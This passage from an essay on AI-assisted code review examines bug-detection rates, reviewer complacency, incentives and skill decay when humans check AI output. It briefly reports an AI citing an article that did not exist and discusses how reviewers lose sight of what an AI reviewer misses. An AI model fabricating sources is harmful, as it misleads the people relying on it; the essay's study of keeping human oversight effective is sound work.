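The low figures in the last row seem to come largely from the choice of models and bugs. GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of the bugs in that row when it revised its own review. In CRBugBench, it found 33.4% of the bugs that were discovered after merging. The 55% for wrong fixes may be too low. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked, so some of the AI's apparent mistakes may have been correct decisions. But the AI could also reject a fix without finding what was wrong with it, although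 most rejections did name the tested defect.

No single value of *c* fits all code. The models in Farrag's test missed fewer than 1% of buggy programs, but those programs were short and came with written requirements. In CRBugBench, the agents did worse on changes that were larger or mixed several file types. The odds of finding a bug were about half as high in a pull request that fixed another bug as in one that added a feature. The odds were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of other files or the project.

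This helps explain why performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The bug in the library's fine limit is of the harder type if the per-borrower rule appears only in another document.

Human reviewers were relatively better at catching maintainability problems, while the agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. A person who reads the unflagged code may therefore add less to the detection of severe bugs than the overall figure of 36% suggests.

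### The argument that neglect becomes cheap

Reading unflagged code takes about as long whether it contains few defects or many. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, manual reviews took 42 minutes on average, for programs with about four seeded defects. If a reviewer finds half of what the AI missed, each additional defect takes about 36 minutes of reading to find when the AI flags 42% of the defects, an hour and three quarters when it flags 80%, and seven hours when it flags 95%. Seven hours is little time to spend finding a flaw that would expose customers' passwords, though it may be too much for a confusing variable name.

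In *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024) makes a stronger case for leaving the work to the AI. He cites an experiment from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which professional recruiters received AI recommendations on job applicants' mathematical ability. The AI was right about 85% of the time for one group and 75% for another. Collins points out that the group with the better AI made the right decision only about 74% of the time, so those recruiters would have done much better by following every recommendation.

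The comparison with code review is only partly valid. A recruiter who overrules the AI replaces its answer, which can turn a right decision into a wrong one, whereas a code reviewer can add a bug to the AI's list without removing anything. Collins's argument is therefore a good reason not to reject AI comments lightly, but it gives no reason other than saving time to skip the unflagged code.

### The argument that better AI weakens the check

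The opposing argument is that *u* will fall as *c* rises. Reviewers have less reason to search when they expect to find nothing, and they get less practice when the AI finds most of the defects. They would then be poorly prepared to catch the defects that the AI misses.

A better AI can reduce the share of defects that escape even if the reviewer becomes less attentive. With *k* = 1, that share is (1 − *c*) × (1 − *u*). If the AI flags 42% of defects and the reviewer finds half of the rest, 29% escape. If the AI flags 80% and the reviewer finds none of the rest, 20% escape. A smaller improvement in the AI may not make up for the lost attention. In CRBugBench, the best agent and independent human reviewers together missed 17.9% of the bugs. If an upgrade raised the agent's detection rate from 71.9% to 80% but led reviewers to stop looking for bugs themselves, 20% would escape.

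#### What happens to vigilance

Research on other automated aids gives some support to this concern. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to monitor a system too little when it is highly reliable. In one study it cites, people detected more of an aid's failures when the aid was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task manually. Making an AI reviewer less accurate would therefore not make people search as thoroughly as they would without one.

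Overall results still usually improve with a better aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people with highly reliable aids tend to be faster and more accurate, while an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time can be worse than no aid. That threshold doesn't translate directly into a value of *c*, because an aid's reliability also depends on its false alarms.

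In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 participants, mostly students, choose uncrewed vehicles for missions with advice from an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable. With the more reliable aid, participants trusted the advice more and made correct decisions about three seconds faster. Overall, reliability did not significantly affect how often they rejected wrong advice. But among those who saw the most detailed explanation of the aid's calculations, the rejection rate fell from 76% with the less reliable aid to 65% with the more reliable one.

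In many settings, a more accurate aid would be worth using even if people caught a smaller share of its errors. If an aid's error rate drops from 35% to 10% while the share of errors people accept rises from 24% to 35%, they accept wrong advice in 3.5% of cases instead of 8.4%. The experiment had no group without an aid, so it doesn't show how either group compares with people working alone.

Dell'Acqua's experiment included a comparison group of recruiters without AI, who spent about 20 seconds on each application. Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI spent about 19 seconds, and those with the 75%-accurate AI spent about 30. The better AI therefore made no clear difference to the time they spent, while the weaker one made them spend longer. The extra time did not make their decisions more accurate, as the two AI groups were within about one percentage point of each other. The group with the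 weaker AI did better only on a scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, and that difference was borderline. Collins adds that the instructions praised the two AIs in different words, so the accuracy figures may not have caused the difference in effort.

None of these studies measured how reviewers search unflagged code. The closest evidence comes from Tufano and colleagues' complete-review condition, where developers still reported nearly as many issues beyond the seeded defects as developers without AI did. But the developers given the draft review had little time to learn to rely on it and no way of knowing it was complete.

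#### Motive and practice

Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on why people might stop checking. As AI errors become rarer, an employer has to pay more to keep people vigilant. Suppose a reviewer receives a bonus whenever a change turns out to be free of defects. The bonus has to be worth at least five times the effort of careful reading if that reading would make the difference in one change out of five, and at least fifty times if it would do so in one out of fifty.

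Reviewers may also search less effectively when their targets are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking highly accurate output can become more expensive because human inspectors miss a larger share of rare targets. Even a reviewer who wants to be careful may therefore have a lower *u* than before.

The effect on skill is harder to predict. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much work people must do themselves to stay competent:

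required share = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from cases where it fails, and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, people must work through 83% of cases when the AI fails in 20% of them, and 95% when it fails in 5%. But this version of the model assumes that people learn only when the AI is wrong. The paper also considers that people may learn from checking correct output. If they learn just as much from that, the required share is 50% however accurate the AI is. Code reviewers presumably learn something about a project whenever they read its code, so their required share is likely to lie between 50% and the higher figures.

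Interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that people can lose both the motivation and the skill to check AI output. Participants checked it less when the stakes seemed low or they trusted the AI more. One participant who generated all code with AI said "my coding skills are getting rusty". Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

#### Misses that the reviewer never sees

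A code reviewer may not get that kind of warning. Reviewers can check the comments an AI makes, but they don't see the defects it missed until those cause trouble, so they can judge its precision much more easily than its recall. In Pereira and colleagues' test, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, yet it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A developer who judged it by its comments could easily conclude that it was thorough.

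*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes operators, such as pilots, who trust a system too much because it fails only once in 10 million hours. AI reviewers miss bugs far more often than that, but human reviewers may not realize it. A team could correct this by running its AI reviewer on old changes with known bugs and telling human reviewers which bugs it missed.

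Such a test could also show where human reading is still worth the time. Wharton's summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the weak areas. The CRBugBench results help identify some of these areas, since a reviewer can see at a glance that a change is large, mixes several types of files or fixes an earlier bug. It is much harder to tell in advance whether a change contains a bug that can't be seen in the changed lines.
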